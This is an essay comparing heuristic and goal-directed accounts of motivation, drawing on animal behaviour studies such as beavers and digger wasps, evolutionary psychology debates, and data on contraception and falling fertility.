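# Heuristics or explicit goals? What human behaviour in new environments shows about motivation

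## What are the two models, and what would count as evidence for each?

Human motivations range from hunger and sexual desire to the wish to finish a degree. Much of human motivation has a biological basis that evolved in populations without contraceptives, refined sugar or purified drugs. People now have all of these, and they also carry out plans that those populations could not have formed, such as saving for a pension or landing on the Moon. Two simple models of the mind explain this behaviour differently.

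The first model treats a person as a *heuristic bundle*, a set of separate dispositions, each triggered by its own cues, with no single represented goal that governs them all. Such a person eats when food smells good and backs away from a cliff edge, but nothing in the brain ties the two behaviours to a common purpose. In the second model, *explicit goal pursuit*, the person represents an outcome and chooses actions because they expect those actions to bring it about. Representing an outcome here requires only that some brain state stands for it before it exists, and that the person's actions change when their beliefs about what leads to it change. The right answer may well be a mixture of the two, but it is hard to say what a mixture would consist of without understanding the pure cases.

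Writers on artificial intelligence care about this because they use human evolution as a precedent for what trained systems might come to want. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on AI risk, moves from squirrels to AI systems within a few paragraphs. The comparison is reliable only if its account of animals and people is accurate.

That account needs some terms from evolutionary biology. An *adaptation* is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors reproduce. Its *ancestral environment* is the set of past conditions under which selection shaped it, so this differs between adaptations. The ancestral environment for digesting milk in adulthood is far more recent than the one for fearing heights. *Inclusive fitness* is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives, so an aunt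 who feeds her nephews through a famine can raise her inclusive fitness without having a child. A *drive* is an evolved motivation, such as hunger or sexual desire, that responds to particular cues. A *proxy* is something an organism pursues that used to accompany the outcome selection favoured but may stop doing so. The standard example is sweetness, which went with nutrition in ancestral foods. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that selection could produce a taste for sweetness far more easily than a concept of nutrition.

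Read the Sequences' online essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* argues that we can't infer a person's motives directly from the evolutionary function of their traits. It uses the taste bud as an example and separates its cause, shape and consequence. The cause is a long run of ancestors who liked sugar and reproduced. The shape is a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry. The consequence in a rich country today may be weight gain and fewer children, the reverse of the pattern that produced the taste bud. Only the shape exists inside the living person, so organisms execute the adaptations that worked for their ancestors, whether or not they work now. This seems right, but it leaves open what those adaptations are. A capacity for planning may also be an adaptation, and a person who executes it is pursuing an explicit goal.

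### Why new environments are informative

In a familiar environment, a good heuristic and a good plan produce the same act, so watching an animal there doesn't show which one it is using. If Anyone Builds It describes a real squirrel and an imaginary one. The real squirrel hoards nuts because it has an urge to, and plausibly doesn't know that winter is the reason. The imaginary squirrel wants to pass on its genes, understands that food runs short in winter, and hoards nuts as part of a strategy.

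The page suggests that the two squirrels might differ in how many nuts they recover. A planner would choose hiding places that it could remember and that thieves could not find, but in a handful of studies real squirrels left more than 70 percent of their nuts unrecovered. This is weak evidence against planning, because a planner with a poor memory would also lose nuts, and might bury extra to compensate. A better test would put both squirrels in a situation where the urge and the plan lead to different behaviour. Suppose someone moves them to a heated enclosure where food arrives every day of the year. Once the planner has learned that the food keeps coming, it has no reason to hoard. The other squirrel keeps burying nuts as long as the days shorten and there are nuts to bury.

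A new environment helps distinguish the two models only when it separates a cue from the outcome that used to accompany it. As long as the two vary together, observation can't show which one the animal is responding to. For example, both squirrels would still hoard in a forest with an unfamiliar kind of nut, so their behaviour there wouldn't be evidence for either model over the other.

### The beaver and the plumber

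Beavers are a real case of this kind. The ethologist Lars Wilsson studied what triggers their dam-building. According to Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build*, young beavers that he released into running water built near-perfect dams at the first attempt. In still or very slow water, they did not build until he played a recording of running water. They then built over the loudspeaker, even when it stood on a dry concrete floor. Gizmodo's *How to Manipulate a Beaver* describes the most important variant, in which Wilsson ran a clear pipe through the burrow, so that water escaped silently and in plain view, and played the sound somewhere else. The beavers covered the speaker and left the pipe open.

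By contrast, a plumber who visits a house with a high water bill and no audible leak shuts every tap, sees the meter still turning, and follows the pipes until she finds the damp patch. If someone had hidden a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water behind the kitchen wall, she might open the wall once, but after that she would switch the speaker off. Sound matters to her only as evidence of where water is escaping, so she ignores it when she has better evidence.

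The facts about beavers are probably less clear-cut than this contrast. Retellings disagree about how beavers respond to silent leaks, which bears directly on the two models. *If Anyone Builds It* says that beavers completely ignore silent leaks, while Gizmodo says that they could not work out how to plug one. A beaver that tries and fails to plug a silent leak has at least noticed that the leak is a problem.

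In the field, Żurowski (1992), in *Building activity of beavers*, recorded 27 dams at 17 sites in the Polish lakelands. The natural flow was loud enough for a human to hear at only one of those sites, though a beaver may hear better. He found no dams along a larger river with plenty of noisy obstructions and good willow on the banks. Beavers on one forest brook used up the winter food around their ponds and then built more dams a few dozen metres downstream, and the new pools gave them a safe route to more trees. He concluded that safety is the main motive for building and that the sound of water may signal damage to a dam. Hartman (1975), in *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow*, tested a single young beaver, which avoided the sound of flowing water even when the sound came without the flow. Kennedy, McCreery and colleagues, in *Environmental cues influence timing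 and location of construction activity*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, note that the evidence for the running-water account comes mainly from captive animals. Their drone surveys of 20 colonies in Montana linked the start of trail clearing, which comes before dam-building, to a narrow range of stream flow, and the location of building to existing canals.

The field evidence counts against the idea that beavers respond to a single cue, but it doesn't show that they plan. Shallow water, or food beyond the edge of the pond, could be a cue just as sound is, and a bundle of heuristics can have several triggers. The silent leak is a good model for a test, but as a finding about beavers it is less well established than its popularity suggests.

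### The digger wasp

The other animal people cite is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. In the version that philosophers know, which the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, the female paralyses a cricket as food for her grubs and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it on the threshold, goes inside to look round, then comes out and pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in to look round again. One wasp did this forty times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for thirty years, partly to raise the worry that humans might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

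Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to the original reports and found much more mixed results. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repeats in 1879. He also described another colony of the same species where the wasps, after two or three of his tricks, seized the cricket by the antennae and dragged it straight in. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested a related wasp on three days, and each day she abandoned the routine within eight rounds. Wooldridge's likely source, a popular biology book of 1931, gave the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result and Fabre's name.

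Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic version in a 1985 study, placing the prey of 31 wasps at up to fifteen different spots around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten broke out of the loop, five gave up searching for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful because prey can jam in the nest if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner had noticed in 1959 that some digger wasps go inside because they must turn round before they can grab the prey and haul it down. He watched one wasp on a steep slope lose her hold on a caterpillar six times. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the hole, and braked it with her legs while she turned.

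The cricket test measures rigidity, which is not the same as lacking a goal. Repetition is evidence against a represented goal only if the repeated act does nothing to achieve that goal, and for some of these wasps it probably does help. Breaking out of the loop does not prove that a wasp has a goal, because a disposition that weakens a little with each use would also stop producing the behaviour after a few rounds.

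Keijzer offers two reasons why the wasp story survived despite the evidence against it. It suits both people who think insects have no minds and people who think all minds are machinery. The experimenter's complete control over the wasp also makes readers stop seeing her as an agent. Human examples of misfiring instinct have a similar appeal, because people remember the vivid failure and forget everyone who adjusted.

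### What each model predicts

Four kinds of observation do better than a single anecdote.

| What happens | Heuristic bundle | Explicit goal pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| The consequences of an act change | The act continues while its cue is present, and fades only with new learning or a weaker drive | The act stops once the person learns that it no longer leads to the outcome, or once they no longer want the outcome |
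| A new means becomes available | The person passes it over unless it resembles an old cue or has already brought a reward | The person can adopt it on the strength of an explanation, before any reward |
| An attempt fails | The person repeats the act, or drops the act and the aim together | The person varies the act and keeps the aim until no promising route remains |
| Two motives conflict | The stronger cue at that moment wins, so choices flip with the setting | The person weighs the outcomes, so choices are steadier across settings and can include steps against a future temptation |

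Changed consequences give the sharpest test, because an experimenter can make a reward unwanted, leave every cue in place, and see whether the animal still works for it. Heuristics alone could more easily produce the behaviour in the other rows. A large enough bundle of them might include "after several failures, try something else", which would make a person or animal look persistent and inventive without representing any outcome. But a goal is sometimes the simpler explanation. One goal explains much more than a separate trigger for each step when someone learns a language, sells a house and sits three examinations in order to practise medicine in another country.

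We can also make the opposite mistake and take a planner with a false belief for a bundle. A plumber who was convinced that sound always marks the leak would cover the loudspeaker too. With people, we can check for this by telling them the truth and watching what they do. Someone who learns that a food is bad for them, agrees, and keeps eating it is not acting on a mistake about nutrition. They may be following a cue, or they may just want the taste and know exactly how to get it.

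### New to whom, and which goal?

Ice cream is *new to the species*. A scoop holds more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment, as Read the Sequences points out. But it is not *new to the person* for most people who eat it, because they have learned about it from experience. They have eaten it since childhood and have a fair idea of what a tub a day would do to them. An adult who buys ice cream may be showing an evolved taste, a long-standing habit or an informed choice, and we can't tell which from the purchase alone. It is just as common for something to be new to the person but not to the species, as a first child is for a parent.

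A situation that is new to the species tests whether an evolved cue still tracks the outcome it used to track, while one that is new to the person tests whether they can work out an action they have had no chance to learn. Evidence for explicit goal pursuit is therefore strongest when the situation is new to the person, because they cannot be relying on habit. But many famous examples of human misfiring involve things that the people concerned have handled all their lives.

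The evidence also depends on which goal is being tested: gene propagation, an evolved proxy such as sweetness, or an aim that the person states. The same behaviour can show explicit pursuit of one of these but not the others. Suppose a man who has said he wants to lose weight drives to a third shop because the first two had sold out of his favourite ice cream. There is no sign that he is trying to spread his genes, and he is failing at his stated aim. But he is pursuing the taste quite explicitly, using a car and a map and changing his plan after each failure. A drive can therefore supply a goal that the person then plans how to reach. Read the Sequences allows for this, since in its account of the modern taste bud, a plan to eat chocolate comes between the desire and the eating.

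The essay also claims that nobody who deliberately aimed to maximise inclusive fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. That is too strong, since one cookie barely affects fitness, but the way people generally eat is evidence against gene propagation as a conscious goal. It is not evidence against people having other explicit goals. A celibate monk may spend thirty years translating a single author, learn two dead languages to do it, and change monasteries to be near the manuscripts. He does nothing to leave descendants, yet he is pursuing an explicit goal as clearly as the plumber is.

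## Why did evolution build drives and not a wish for descendants?

Hardly anyone wants descendants above all else, even though natural selection favours traits that help to spread the genes behind them. Someone who did want this, and who could plan, would not need a sweet tooth, a fear of heights or sexual desire, because they could work out what to eat, where to stand and whom to marry. The reasons evolution did not produce such people affect how much planning we should expect to find in human motivation.

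### Past selection and present behaviour

The best-known explanation comes from *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), in which the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that organisms carry out programs built by past selection and do not strive to maximise their fitness. An animal receives its genes at conception, before it meets the conditions it will live in, and it has those genes because of what they did in earlier generations. Present conditions affect which genes will be common in future, but they cannot have shaped the brains that now face them. When an animal's behaviour suits its surroundings, this is because those surroundings still resemble the past in the ways that matter to its adaptations.

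One of Tooby and Cosmides' examples is incest avoidance. The children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, so selection favoured people who avoided mating with their siblings. Nobody can see relatedness directly, but for most of human history the children someone grew up with were often their brothers and sisters. Tooby and Cosmides think that people have a mechanism that treats closeness in the first few years of life as a sign of kinship and dampens sexual interest. Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated boys and girls together in small groups from infancy, and according to Tooby and Cosmides, these children grew up without sexual interest in each other.

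The kibbutz separates a cue from the outcome it used to accompany, as a good test must. These people presumably knew who their parents were, so a false belief that they were siblings doesn't explain the result. But avoiding a handful of people barely reduces the chance of having children when there are plenty of other partners, so even someone who badly wanted descendants might have followed the feeling.

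Tooby and Cosmides think that the idea of organisms striving for fitness comes from confusing natural selection with the pursuit of a purpose. The two look a little alike because both involve feedback, and people are used to explaining behaviour by purposes, so they easily assume that the "goal" of evolution must also be the goal of the organism. Tooby and Cosmides do say that some psychological mechanisms represent a state of the world and adjust behaviour until it comes about. Their thesis therefore excludes the goal of maximising fitness but is compatible with the explicit pursuit of many others. This is consistent with their remark that an organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits", because one of those programs can be a planner.

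They also argue that planning always depends on the past, because emotions sort each new situation into a type that our ancestors met repeatedly. This is plausible for someone who loses a promotion to a rival, since our ancestors also lost status to rivals. It is less clear which ancestral situation corresponds to trying to prove a theorem.

### Could an animal aim at fitness directly?

The argument from timing explains why adaptations suit past environments, but not why selection never produced a general wish for descendants, which would have been useful then and might have carried over to the present.

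One reason is that no animal can observe its own fitness, which biologists define as the average number of offspring produced by animals of its design. If a man dies childless in a rockfall at twenty, his lack of children is almost no evidence about his design. Selection can favour one design over another because many individuals carry each design over many generations, but someone deciding whether to eat a berry has only one life and can't wait to see how the choice affects their number of descendants. They need a cue that is available now, such as a bitter taste. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), the anthropologist Donald Symons makes the same point about sexual attraction. He says selection could not have produced a detector of a woman's age as such, only detectors of visible features that reliably went with age.

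This argument is limited because children are visible and easy to count, so selection could in principle have produced an overriding wish for many surviving children. That wish would also have been a proxy for fitness, but a much closer one than a taste for sweetness.

The things that promote fitness also have little in common. A good meal, a good mate and a good response to a leopard share no feature that an animal could look for. Symons uses this to attack an idea he quotes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, that social behaviour comes from a single deep rule such as rearing as many offspring as possible. He compares a mind with only that rule to a chess program whose only rule is "win", which would have no way to choose a move.

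The comparison shows only that a goal is not enough by itself. Working chess programs do contain a definition of winning, alongside ways to generate moves and judge positions. A mind could likewise have a general wish for descendants and, beneath it, specialised mechanisms for finding food, choosing mates and avoiding leopards. Fitness doesn't rule out this design in principle, so its absence needs a more historical explanation.

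### Drives came first

If Anyone Builds It gives such an explanation by comparing its real squirrel with its imaginary planner. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters long before any squirrel brain could reason like the planner. But an ancestor with a slight tendency to hide nuts was slightly more likely to live until spring, and selection could strengthen that tendency a little at a time. Selection could not build the plan gradually in this way, because a squirrel with a faint wish for descendants, and no idea that stored food would help, is no better off than one without the wish.

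A squirrel born in spring must start hoarding in its first autumn, before it has seen a winter. Even a very intelligent squirrel could not have learned from experience that food was about to run out, and it has nobody to tell it. It must inherit either the urge to hoard or the knowledge of winter, and the urge is far simpler.

*If Anyone Builds It* applies the same reasoning to taste. For people to want nutrition itself, genes would have had to supply a concept of health, some knowledge of how healthy foods taste and smell, and a link from that knowledge to appetite. A liking for sweetness needed only a link between a sensor and an existing reward system. According to the wiki entry *Adaptation Executors*, if taste buds did pursue fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Selection can produce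 such corrections when a shortage recurs often enough, and rats short of salt do develop a strong appetite for it. But a salt appetite is another drive with its own trigger, and it doesn't correct other shortages.

Drives evolved before the ability to plan, but that order doesn't explain why they still controlled behaviour once people could think about their descendants. The reason is probably that a wish for descendants would have added little. People who wanted sex and loved the babies that followed had descendants whether or not they wished for them. The wish would have made a large difference only when people could have sex without reproducing, and cheap, reliable contraception is only a few generations old. Letting a plan override the drives was also dangerous, since a person who ignored hunger because of a mistaken theory about health could starve.

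### When does a represented goal pay?

People sometimes let what they know about nutrition override their cravings, as *If Anyone Builds It* concedes in a footnote. Selection must therefore have favoured brains in which represented outcomes partly control behaviour, even though it did not make reproduction the top goal.

Planning takes time and memory, and it depends on beliefs that may be wrong. If a problem keeps recurring and the same response always solves it, a trigger is faster and uses fewer resources. Someone who stopped to consider whether to blink at an approaching insect would blink too late. Squirrels face the same winter problem every year, so the urge to store food works well enough. A represented goal is more useful when the best means vary from one occasion to the next, and change faster than selection could add a new trigger for each, because the animal can then use any fact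 it happens to learn. For example, a hunter whose prey has moved to another valley needs to find out where it went.

Although Symons opposes the idea of fitness-striving, he calls the human organism "an active assessor and planner". He thinks that consciousness mostly deals with what is rare, difficult or still to come, while everyday matters become unconscious habit. One of his examples is a person who steps out of the way of a truck. Nobody has an evolved truck detector, so the person presumably relies on much older machinery for seeing and moving. But they can also read that the quarry sends out its trucks on weekdays and take their walk on Sunday, which this machinery would not achieve by itself.

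The biologist Richard Alexander thought that human life was unpredictable mainly because of other people. His paper *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms*, from the same year and journal as those by Symons and by Tooby and Cosmides, argues that social life was the main source of selection for the modern human mind. People imagine what might happen if they acted in different ways, and through language they can learn what others have imagined. This makes planning much less risky, because a person can learn from a mistake without making it.

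Alexander's most everyday example is his father, a farmer. His father planted along the contours of his land, grew grass in the channels where water ran off, and put black locust trees on useless slopes to supply fence posts, all new to the neighbourhood. He took the ideas from farming magazines, university circulars and the practice of distant farmers, choosing those he thought would work for him. The neighbours watched with interest, and he too decided what to try next by watching. The locust trees failed about a decade later, when wood-boring beetles arrived.

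As Alexander says, there can be no genes for grass waterways, yet planning of this kind could still be an adaptation. The goals that people plan for may be several steps away from reproduction. In his account, someone may seek status, which tends to go with power, power with wealth, and wealth with the resources for raising children. The person may never think about reproduction, and may angrily deny that it is a motive if someone suggests it. The general account of costs and benefits is plausible but hard to test, because past reasoning leaves few traces and nobody can rerun human evolution without social life.

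### Does counting children show how the mind works?

Alexander also makes a stronger claim. He expects that people's flexible decisions, including his father's about the farm, will ultimately tend to increase their reproductive success. If so, people's behaviour would still favour reproduction in new conditions, almost as though they were aiming at it. An obvious test is to compare how many children people have when they behave differently. Paul Turke, also of the University of Michigan, defended research of this kind. Symons wrote his essay largely against Turke, whose *Just do it* (1990) came directly after it in the journal.

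Symons thinks counting offspring reveals very little about the design of the mind. Suppose fever is an adaptation against infection. The animals with the highest fevers may still have the fewest young, because they had the worst infections. We also don't need to count the children of short-sighted people to know that the lens of the eye is for focusing light.

The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon found that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children on average than other men of the same age. Turke took this as evidence that striving for a reputation for fierceness is an adaptation to particular circumstances. Symons replied that Chagnon measured killing, not reputation, and that many psychological mechanisms could have produced the correlation. Some of these, such as a general tendency to copy successful people, would not be specific to killing.

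Symons recommends looking instead at new environments, which he calls natural experiments on adaptations. Fast food may tell us more about the mechanisms of human appetite than the cooking of hunter-gatherers does, and he thinks even the ruinous smoking of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest, is useful evidence about the brain. When an adaptation does something harmful in new conditions, researchers can see which cue it was using. But Symons also gives an example that complicates this approach. Margie Profet proposed that pregnancy sickness evolved to keep toxins away from the embryo. The few societies said to lack it mostly live on maize, and a shortage of niacin in such a diet may stop the mechanism from developing. The evidence for this is thin, but the possibility is important. A new environment can alter a mechanism as well as expose it, so odd behaviour in new conditions doesn't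 always come from the original mechanism.

The case for studying behaviour is stronger than Symons allows. Selection acts on animals' brains only through what the animals do. As the essay *What is a human universal* notes, selection can act on thoughts and feelings only when they motivate behaviour. Alexander adds that researchers can hardly identify a mechanism before they have some idea of what it is for. He compares studying behaviour with Darwin's work on sterile insects, which help to raise young that are not their own. Darwin started with this puzzling behaviour and showed that selection could explain it, long before anyone could describe the genes involved.

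This approach can work very well with other animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parasitic wasp that lays its eggs in the pupae of blowflies, where the young mate with each other before the females leave. The first wasp to reach a pupa lays about 91 percent daughters, but a later arrival lays many more sons. Counting grandchildren explains the difference. When all the young are hers, a few sons are enough to mate with their sisters, and any more would be wasted. When another female's daughters are there too, extra sons have extra mates. The wasp needn't represent grandchildren to do this, because it only needs a cue that another female has been there first. So a close match between behaviour and fitness doesn't show that the animal is aiming at fitness.

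Tibetan polyandry, in which one woman has several husbands, illustrates the disagreement about humans. A study by John and Stamati Crook found that polyandry increased reproduction in some Tibetan circumstances. Symons objects that those circumstances included landlords, monasteries and taxes, none of which had existed long enough to shape a psychological mechanism. Alexander agrees that there are no genes for polyandry, but he thinks selection favoured genes for weighing advantages and disadvantages, and that these lead people to polyandry where it gives them more descendants.

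Part of this dispute is verbal. Schmitt and Pilcher (2004), in *Evaluating evidence of psychological adaptation*, note that some evolutionists use "adaptation" for anything that now helps a creature survive and reproduce, whereas most reserve it for the products of past selection. Polyandry could qualify in the first sense but not the second. There is also a real question about what the cost-benefit mechanism is sensitive to, and Alexander's father shows why it is hard to answer. He would have planted along the contours whether he wanted descendants or only a good harvest. Researchers need cases in which people can prosper without having more descendants. Symons points to one in industrial societies, where most people knowingly have far fewer children than they could. Alexander can still reply that the mechanism tracked reproduction in past environments, and he insists on that qualification,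 but it brings his view much closer to that of Tooby and Cosmides.

### Did evolution have one target?

There is a good argument that selection had no single target for the drives to miss, although contrasting them with a wish for descendants suggests that it did. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait in particular conditions, but what selection favours is the trait itself. Similarly, the traits that help a runner win a cross-country race depend on the course. One course rewards climbing and another rewards sprinting, so a runner built for the first may do badly on the second.

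Selection can reverse when conditions change. A bacterium that makes both a poison and its antidote does well among neighbours that the poison kills. Once all the neighbours carry the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, and selection favours bacteria that have stopped. Similarly, thick fur that helps an animal in a cold period becomes a burden when the climate warms. Some of the conflict among human urges may have a similar origin. People may be drawn to both rest and exertion because each was the better choice often enough, not because either urge is a failed attempt to pursue a single goal.

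Tooby and Cosmides point out that a body also can't maximise the fitness of all its genes, because sexual reproduction passes on different sets of them by different routes. A wish to spread one's genes would therefore have to be about a particular set. In many flowering plants, for example, genes in the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, pass only through seeds, while genes in the nucleus pass through both seeds and pollen. A mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant making pollen can spread if the plant then sets more seed, at the expense of the genes in the nucleus.

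Symons says that fitness-maximising exists neither in the design nor in the designer, and on this point he seems to be right. One could reply that "evolution selected for fitness" is harmless as long as we remember that it is shorthand, since we also say that a chess player is trying to win, even though winning positions differ from one opponent to the next. But a chess player has the aim in mind from the first move and uses it to correct mistakes, and a lineage of animals has no such aim to guide it.

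A better reply is that the argument about drives doesn't depend on evolution having a single target. It requires only a drive that had a certain effect in the ancestral environment and persists after the effect has changed. The taste for sweetness is one such drive. The objection does count against the more dramatic story that people were built to pursue their genetic interests and abandoned them once they became clever enough. As far as anyone can tell, none of our ancestors had that goal.

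## What does contraception show about the wish to reproduce?

People who use contraception have sex while preventing pregnancy. The standard evolutionary explanation is that selection gave people a desire for sex and a readiness to love babies once they arrive, which was enough for people to reproduce as long as sex led to pregnancy. On Econlib in 2010, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes a well-known version from Robert Wright's book *The Moral Animal*, in which this design faltered only once contraceptive technology arrived.

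On this account, a couple using a condom resemble the beavers that built over a loudspeaker, because in both cases a drive keeps responding to its cues after its old result has disappeared. But the couple are also acting on a plan to prevent that result. They know what the condom does, and they bought it because they want sex and don't want a baby this year.

Hundreds of millions of women now use contraception, and birth rates are low and falling. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population needs roughly 2.1 to replace itself without migration. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026) reports that, by another UN count, 131 of 237 countries and areas, with about 68 percent of the world's people, are below that level.

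The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the UN's estimates of global fertility are too high. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, the UN gives 2.23 births per woman for 2026, while they calculate at most 2.19, just under their estimate of the global replacement rate, 2.20. They admit that the gap is within measurement error. Very low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. In 2025, Thailand recorded 0.87 births per woman and Colombia 1.01.

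These figures show that most people have fewer children than they could, but not why. People might not want children, or might want only one or two. They might even want many descendants and believe that a few well-educated children are the best way to get them.

### Sex without the children

In many traditional societies, men with more wealth or status have more children. In industrial societies this link is much weaker and sometimes reversed, which critics have taken as a failure of evolutionary explanations. If sexual desire is a proxy for reproduction, though, status might still bring men more sex without more children.

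The anthropologist Daniel Pérusse tested this among French-speaking men in Quebec. Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, compared their social status with both the number of children they had and the number of conceptions their sex lives would probably have caused without contraception. Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, sets out the second measure as a formula:

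potential conceptions = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*Pᵢ*]

Here *p* is the chance of conception from one act of intercourse, and *Pᵢ* is the number of acts with partner *i*. The expression in square brackets is the chance that this partner would have conceived at least once, and the formula adds these chances over all partners. The number of partners matters more than the number of acts, because a woman who is already pregnant can't conceive again. If *p* were 3 percent, a man who had sex a hundred times with one partner would score about 0.95, while a man who had sex ten times with each of ten partners would score about 2.6.

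After Pérusse controlled for age, status had no correlation with the number of children. Its correlation with potential conceptions was 0.16 overall and 0.63 among unmarried men in their thirties. Pérusse claims in his abstract that status accounts for as much as 62 percent of the variation in potential fertility, but a correlation of 0.16 corresponds to less than 3 percent, so the larger figure can't apply to the whole sample. He also calls the sample representative, which Kanazawa disputes. It consisted of 433 acquaintances of students at two universities, and some analyses used as few as eight people.

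Kanazawa repeated the test with the General Social Survey, which interviews a nationally representative sample of American adults. Among 3,181 men, those with higher incomes reported more partners since age eighteen and more frequent sex in the past year, after he allowed for age, race, marital status and religion. Among unmarried women, income made no difference to the number of recent partners. The effect for men was real but small, and richer men had a very slight tendency to have fewer children.

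Both men conclude that high-status men would have more children without contraception. This assumes that people would have the same sex lives without it, which is doubtful, because fear of pregnancy has often kept people from having sex. Kanazawa also says that men's brains have difficulty comprehending contraception, but the men in his survey probably understood it well enough to use it. Knowing that sex wouldn't lead to a child didn't stop them from wanting it, as it would have if they had wanted sex only as a means to a child.

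The evidence therefore supports the standard argument about evolved proxies. People still desire sex when they know it won't produce children, and status still seems to help men satisfy that desire. But the studies count partners and acts, so they can't show whether a man was responding to a chance meeting or had planned for months to meet someone.

### Could a small family be the best way to spread one's genes?

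Having as many children as possible has never been a reliable way to have many descendants. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that a creature that reproduced at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world. Parents have limited food and time, and children who get too little of either may die or fail to find a mate. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) used church registers from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland to follow families over three generations, and found evidence of a trade-off between how many children parents had and how well those children did.

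Some researchers have proposed that small modern families work in the same way. Parents with two children can give each more schooling and money than parents with six can, and if these advantages pass down the generations, the smaller family might eventually have more descendants. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed instead that people evolved to seek wealth and status, and to balance family size against them, because these advantages used to help children survive and reproduce. In a rich country nearly every child survives anyway, so parents who limit their families to give their children an advantage end up with fewer but better-off descendants.

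Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) compared these ideas in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, using data on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They used Swedish registers to trace these people's descendants until the end of 2009. They measured social success by school marks, university entrance and family income, and reproductive success by survival to sixteen, marriage by forty and number of children.

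Children from small families did better socially. Those from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more, enough to lift an average pupil to roughly the 63rd percentile. The benefit was largest in families that already had high status, and smaller advantages remained among the original parents' grandchildren and great-grandchildren. But the later generations of small families did not survive, marry or reproduce at higher rates.

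Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's long-term fitness. For every living descendant, they calculated how many more children that descendant would have at the Swedish birth and death rates of 2009. They multiplied this number by the share of genes the descendant had inherited from the original person (a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild) and added up the results. Estimated fitness rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children, with a correlation of 0.84, and did not level off even in the largest families. People in this group had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number that would have maximised their fitness.

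Family size was not randomly assigned, so the parents of large families may have been unusually healthy or well suited to raising them. Sweden's welfare state also protected their children from the shortages that Finnish families had faced. Even so, the straight line is strong evidence that having fewer children did not lead to more descendants.

This doesn't completely rule out gene propagation as a goal, because parents might have wanted descendants and wrongly believed that two educated children would produce more of them. But few parents explain a small family by saying that it will give them more great-grandchildren. They usually talk about money, time and what they want for the children they have. In Kaplan's explanation, which the Swedish results support, parents deliberately pursue one proxy, their children's status, at the expense of another.

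### Smaller families before modern contraceptives

The people in the Swedish study had their first child at about 26 on average, so most became parents in the 1940s and 1950s, before the contraceptive pill came on the market in 1960. French birth rates had started to fall much earlier, in the late eighteenth century, when couples relied mainly on withdrawal and abstinence. New technology that separated sex from reproduction, which the standard argument relies on, can't explain the French decline.

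A similar change took place in the Spanish countryside. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón* follows individual families in a small area of the region and uses height as a measure of living standards. Shorter parents, who tended to be poorer, were more likely to stop having children while they could still have more. The children of couples who stopped early grew taller on average than those of couples who did not limit their families. The researchers think a tight family budget may have been reason enough to stop.

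Stopping in this way is better evidence of explicit goal pursuit than using the pill. Someone on the pill can satisfy sexual desire without thinking about pregnancy at the time. A couple who use withdrawal have to act against the desire when it is strongest, to avoid a birth nine months away. They may have learned the practice from neighbours, and some may have followed a local norm without much thought. But a couple who have three children and then start taking precautions seem to have some idea of how many children they want.

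Birth spacing is older still, though parents don't always plan it. The review *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* reports that !Kung mothers in the Kalahari carry their children for longer in areas with many predators, which delays the next conception. A mother who carries her child to protect it from leopards may not be thinking about when she will have another. Prolonged breastfeeding can also suppress ovulation, whether or not she wants to delay another pregnancy.

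Parents in many past societies also abandoned or killed newborns they could not raise. This complicates the second half of the standard argument, because love for a newborn was not automatic. It could depend on whether there was enough food, whether the father would help, and how old the previous child was. Selection may have favoured this dependence, since a mother who tried to raise every baby in a famine might lose them all. So a decision not to raise a child does not always mean that a drive has misfired.

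### Wanting children directly

Caplan thinks the standard argument underestimates how much people want children. He says most women, and even a majority of men, admit to some degree of "baby fever", and he quotes Biblical passages in which God promises people descendants as numerous as the stars. Whoever wrote these passages, thousands of years before Darwin, expected readers to see a vast number of descendants as a wonderful reward. A reader of Caplan's objected that a warlike tribe might want to be numerous even if its members didn't want the work of raising children. That may explain some of the passages, but in Genesis God makes the promise to Abraham himself.

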